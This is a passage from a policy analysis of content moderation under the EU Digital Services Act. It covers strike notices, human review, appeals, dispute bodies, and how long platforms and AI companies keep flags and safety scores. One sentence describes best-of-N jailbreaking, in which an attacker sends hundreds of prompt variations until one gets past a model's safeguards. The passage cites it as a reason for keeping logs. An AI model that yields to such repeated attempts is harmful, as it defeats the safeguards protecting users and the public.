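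Discord, a chat service with more than 90 million daily users, introduced a new warning system in 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Discord is moving away from permanent bans*, the warnings tell users which rule they broke and what penalty they received, and a settings page shows the account's overall standing. Bluesky has promised similar notices. MediaPost reports that the Oversight Board proposed a dashboard for Meta that would list a user's violations, explain what part AI played in judging their posts and show how to appeal.

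The best evidence for notices is the Facebook study in which deleting a comment and warning its author worked, but silently hiding it did not. The study did not test whether notices work better when they also tell people about the effect on their account.

A penalty notice can't always name an offending post. Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that when the company acts against a server (a group chat space) dedicated to child exploitation, it may also warn or restrict members who posted nothing against the rules. A notice to those members would have to name the server instead.

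X objected in Mekić's case that explanations help spammers adapt. The DSA already partly addresses this by not requiring platforms to give a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. The exemption could cover most account closures. In the year to March 2026, for example, Discord disabled 47.8 million accounts for spam and 3.2 million for all other reasons. Leerssen has also warned that explanations could help abusers, but he considers the risk mostly theoretical while so many platforms explain so little.

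A notice can also name the post and the penalty without revealing the classifier's threshold. A spammer would learn that one message had failed, which he could find out anyway by checking from a second account. Exempting suspected spam from the notice requirement does more harm to a real person whom the software mistakes for a spammer, because she gets no explanation and depends entirely on the appeal.

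### Reading the posts before closing the account

X's reviewer cleared Mekić's post five days after the software restricted his account. The same review on the first day would have prevented the restriction.

A reviewer needs to read every post behind a penalty that rests on several strikes, because small error rates add up. Suppose 9% of strikes are wrong, roughly Meta's published rate for removals, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of three strikes is wrong is then 1 − 0.91³, or 25%. For seven strikes, where Facebook first stops people from posting, it is 48%, so nearly half the people at that step would belong on a lower one. Reading only the last post would miss most of these cases.

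Companies object that human review costs too much at their scale. If each review took five minutes, Discord would need roughly 270,000 hours, or about 170 people working full time for a year, to review its 3.2 million account closures for reasons other than spam. Reviewing the spam closures as well would take about 2,500 more people. The 170 reviewers look affordable for a large company, but the additional 2,500 probably aren't. For spam, Discord could instead review a random sample of 2,000 accounts, which would be enough to estimate an error rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point. At that rate, it would be wrongly closing about 480,000 accounts a year for spam.

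Reviewing the 862,000 accounts that Discord closed for sexual content involving children would take about 45 of the 170 reviewers. The distress this work would cause them is a better argument against reviewing every case than the expense. Reviewers could skip exact copies of known abuse images and read only the cases that depend on a classifier's prediction.

Appeals show that a second look finds mistakes. Discord received appeals from 585,307 accounts and lifted at least one penalty on 60,686 of them, about 10%. It reversed 22% of appealed decisions about self-harm, 17% about hateful conduct, and 0.1% about violent extremism. In the category closest to the journalist's case, it granted about 8% of appeals, or 25,774 in a year. Discord warns against treating every reversal as an enforcement failure, and the appeals also cover warnings and temporary limits. Still, a reviewer could have caught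 many of these mistakes before the penalty took effect.

### Complaints to the platform

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to run a free internal complaint system. Users have at least six months to challenge a decision to remove or hide a post, suspend an account or stop payments. If the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, or that the user's conduct did not justify the penalty, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

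Article 20(6) prohibits platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) records that the European Commission was asked in January how it enforces that rule. MediaPost's account of the Oversight Board's decision mentions a lack of human oversight even in appeals over "longstanding and widely followed accounts", although Meta says that people make the final decision.

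Article 20 does not list strikes among the decisions a user can challenge. The journalist could challenge the removal of her post, and the platform would have to restore it if she was right. The article does not expressly require the platform to cancel the strike too, so that depends on the platform's own rules. Facebook, TikTok and Bluesky undo the effect on the account after a successful appeal. A hidden label on her whole account is easier to challenge under Article 20, because it reduces the visibility of her posts.

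HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested these channels between April 2024 and July 2025 and found "serious deficiencies". It reported illegal content and then pursued complaints and disputes, so its findings apply more directly to people who report posts than to penalised authors.

### Taking a dispute outside

Users who lose an appeal, or who don't want to wait for a decision, can turn to an independent dispute body under Article 21. National regulators have certified nine of them in eight EU countries. Platforms pay nearly all the costs and must engage in good faith, but the decisions do not bind them.

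Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe has also accepted disputes about posts and accounts that platforms have restricted or demoted without removing them. A user can therefore contest a hidden label there if she finds out about it and the case concerns a policy the Centre covers.

The platforms usually lose. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that User Rights, a Berlin dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. Where it reviewed the substance, the figure was 72.1%. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success.)

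In two-thirds of User Rights' decisions about restricted content, the platform had not supplied the information needed for a full review, and the user nearly always won by default. Appeals Centre Europe has the same problem with account suspensions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, so the centre could examine the evidence in only about 2% of them.

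YouTube told reporters in October 2025 that it was withholding content because the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first cases. Thomas Hughes, who heads the Centre, stopped short of accusing the platforms of systematic non-compliance, Courthouse News reports.

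Some of the failure may be technical. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their systems and assemble a user's enforcement history. If a company can't produce that history for a dispute body within weeks, its moderators probably don't see it before they close an account. Linked decision records would help both the dispute body and the moderators.

Platforms often don't change their decision even when the user wins the dispute. The platform's final treatment of the post matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, including cases where User Rights had agreed with the platform. Users got what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Just filing a dispute can still help, because platforms corrected their decision early in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases.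 That share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another.

The process is also slow for minor penalties. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to rule, which is most of the 90 days before a TikTok strike expires.

People whose accounts are hacked may be penalized for posts they never wrote, and they have less recourse. Hungary's dispute body has rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack, because it found no separate decision to challenge. Appeals Centre Europe does not cover hacked accounts.

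### How long content, flags and scores last

When a strike stops counting, the company may still keep the data behind it. The table compares the retention periods in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's developer documentation, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and Discord's retention page. The entry for X comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic makes the Claude chatbot. The OpenAI row covers software that businesses build on OpenAI's models.

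| Service | Content | Scores, flags and identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat; up to 2 years if software flags it | Safety scores for flagged chats, up to 7 years |
| OpenAI's developer service | Up to 30 days in abuse logs by default | Classifier results in the same logs, for the same period |
| Google's Gemini | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers read | Some security and abuse data for longer, with no stated limit |
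| Discord | Until the user deletes it; public posts for up to 2 years | Email and phone number for 180 days after the account closes, or up to 2 years after a report or flag |
| X | Not covered by the clause | Email and phone number of a suspended account, possibly forever |

Anthropic's current terms still allow it to keep a safety score for five years after deleting the conversation, if software flagged that conversation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for business customers. The rule is narrower than in 2024, when Anthropic kept scores for seven years for all its products, whether or not software had flagged the chat. The storage periods for conversations and scores are both maximums, so the company may delete the data sooner.

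Suppose the journalist uses Claude to research her article on the police unit, and a classifier flags the chat in 2026. Anthropic could delete the chat in 2028 and keep the score until 2033. If a reviewer saw "child safety, 0.97" beside her account in 2030, nobody could check what she had asked or whether the chat included her draft article. The company could not run a better classifier on the deleted chat either, so if she disputed the score, it could not tell whether she was right.

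Anthropic may have harmless uses for old scores, such as comparing versions of a classifier, but it can do this without linking them to a person. Its retention pages do not specify whether the scores stay linked to an account. If the company removes the link when it deletes the chat, it avoids most of the problem.

Deleting content too early causes the same problem on social networks, so a platform should keep a removed post for as long as it can contribute to a penalty, plus the time allowed for a complaint. At Meta, a strike can contribute to a ban almost a year later, and the user then has six months to complain, so Meta would need to keep the post for about 18 months. TikTok, whose strikes last 90 days, would need to keep it for about nine months. A dispute under way would extend either period.

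Short retention could let repeat offenders start afresh. Stopping someone from returning requires an email address or phone number and a record of the ban, but not years of scores. Discord takes roughly this approach, although a report by another user can extend its 180-day retention period to two years. X goes much further, and if it deletes the posts that led to a suspension but blocks the owner's phone number forever, nobody can check whether the permanent block is justified. Bans with an end date avoid this problem, and in 2023 Discord began replacing many of its permanent bans with one-year bans.

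AI companies have a harder version of the same problem, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, even if Anthropic had previously agreed to keep nothing. Only approved reviewers can read the data, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter. Some organisations can now use one of those models without the 30-day requirement.

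Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's requirement with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's servers or under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. A customer who wants to appeal can look up the content and choose to share it.

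This solves part of the problem, because the customer under suspicion holds the evidence. But OpenAI can act on the signal without anyone there having read the text, so the customer has to give up some privacy to get a proper review. The exception is images that software flags as possible child abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

### Keeping flags out of other uses

An advertising team might want to keep adverts away from people with moderation flags, and a ranking team might want to rank their posts lower. Either use would turn a doubtful finding about one post into a lasting disadvantage for its author that no appeal could reverse.

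Some companies have made promises of this kind. Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and that it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, but the separation makes it hard to link a reviewer's opinion of a chat to the user. OpenAI's moderation tool, which other companies use to score text, stores nothing they submit, though those companies may keep the scores themselves.

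X restricts what outside developers may infer about its users, including their sex lives, trade union membership and any "alleged or actual commission of a crime". Developers also need express consent before linking an X account to a person or device outside X. These rules do not apply to X itself, whose label for suspected child exploitation comes close to alleging a crime.

Safety teams also reuse flags. An archived Anthropic privacy policy allowed the company to train models for its trust and safety team on flagged chats, even if the user had not agreed to training. This is reasonable because classifiers need examples, as long as someone corrects wrong flags first.

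A company's internal promises cannot override a valid court order. Discord received 10,046 legal requests from American authorities in the year to March 2026, about half of them search warrants, and produced information in response to 82%. It also volunteered information to the police 178 times, not counting its reports to the clearing house for child-exploitation material. Its figures do not show how often the information included moderation flags. A company can refuse requests that have no legal force, but only deleting a flag before a binding request arrives ensures that the company will not have to hand it over.

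Outsiders have little evidence that any of these limits work. Mekić learned only through court-ordered disclosure that X kept advertising labels on him alongside moderation records. A log of every query, like the one Anthropic describes for its reviewers, would let an auditor check whether an advertising system had read moderation data.

### What a regulator would need to count

Article 24 of the DSA requires platforms to publish the number and outcomes of out-of-court disputes, the median time they took and the share of decisions the platform carried out. A regulator can compare those figures with the dispute bodies' own. The figures do not show whether a platform keeps its judgments of posts separate from its judgments of accounts. To check that, a regulator would need similar figures on the separation itself.

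| Figure | What it would show | Closest figure today |
|---|---|---|
| Share of account penalties that fail a review of every strike behind them | The error rate per account | Discord's 10% of accounts that appealed |
| Share of restricted accounts with only one flagged post | How often a single judgment spreads to the person | None in the DSA template |
| Share of successful post appeals after which the strike and any label also went | Whether appeals reach the account | Share of dispute decisions carried out |
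| Number of active penalties whose posts the platform has deleted | Whether judgments outlive their evidence | Share of disputes where the platform sends no content |
| Share of posts whose outcome changes when only the author's record changes | Whether old flags affect new judgments | None in the DSA template |
| Number of times other departments or outside bodies obtained flags | Whether the limits on reuse hold | Counts of police requests |

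The success rate of appeals depends on whether it is calculated per appeal or per account. Discord's tables list about 1.07 million appeals, of which it granted 7.7%, but it lifted a penalty on 10.4% of the accounts that appealed. The rates differ because many people appealed more than once. Per-decision figures understate how many people a platform has wronged at least once.

Measuring the first figure would take little work. The audit described earlier, which reviews every strike behind a random sample of penalties, would take 250 hours for 1,000 accounts with three strikes each, at five minutes a post. If a quarter of the accounts had a wrong strike, the audit would estimate that share to within about three percentage points. It should include people who never appealed, because the figures on complaints leave them out.
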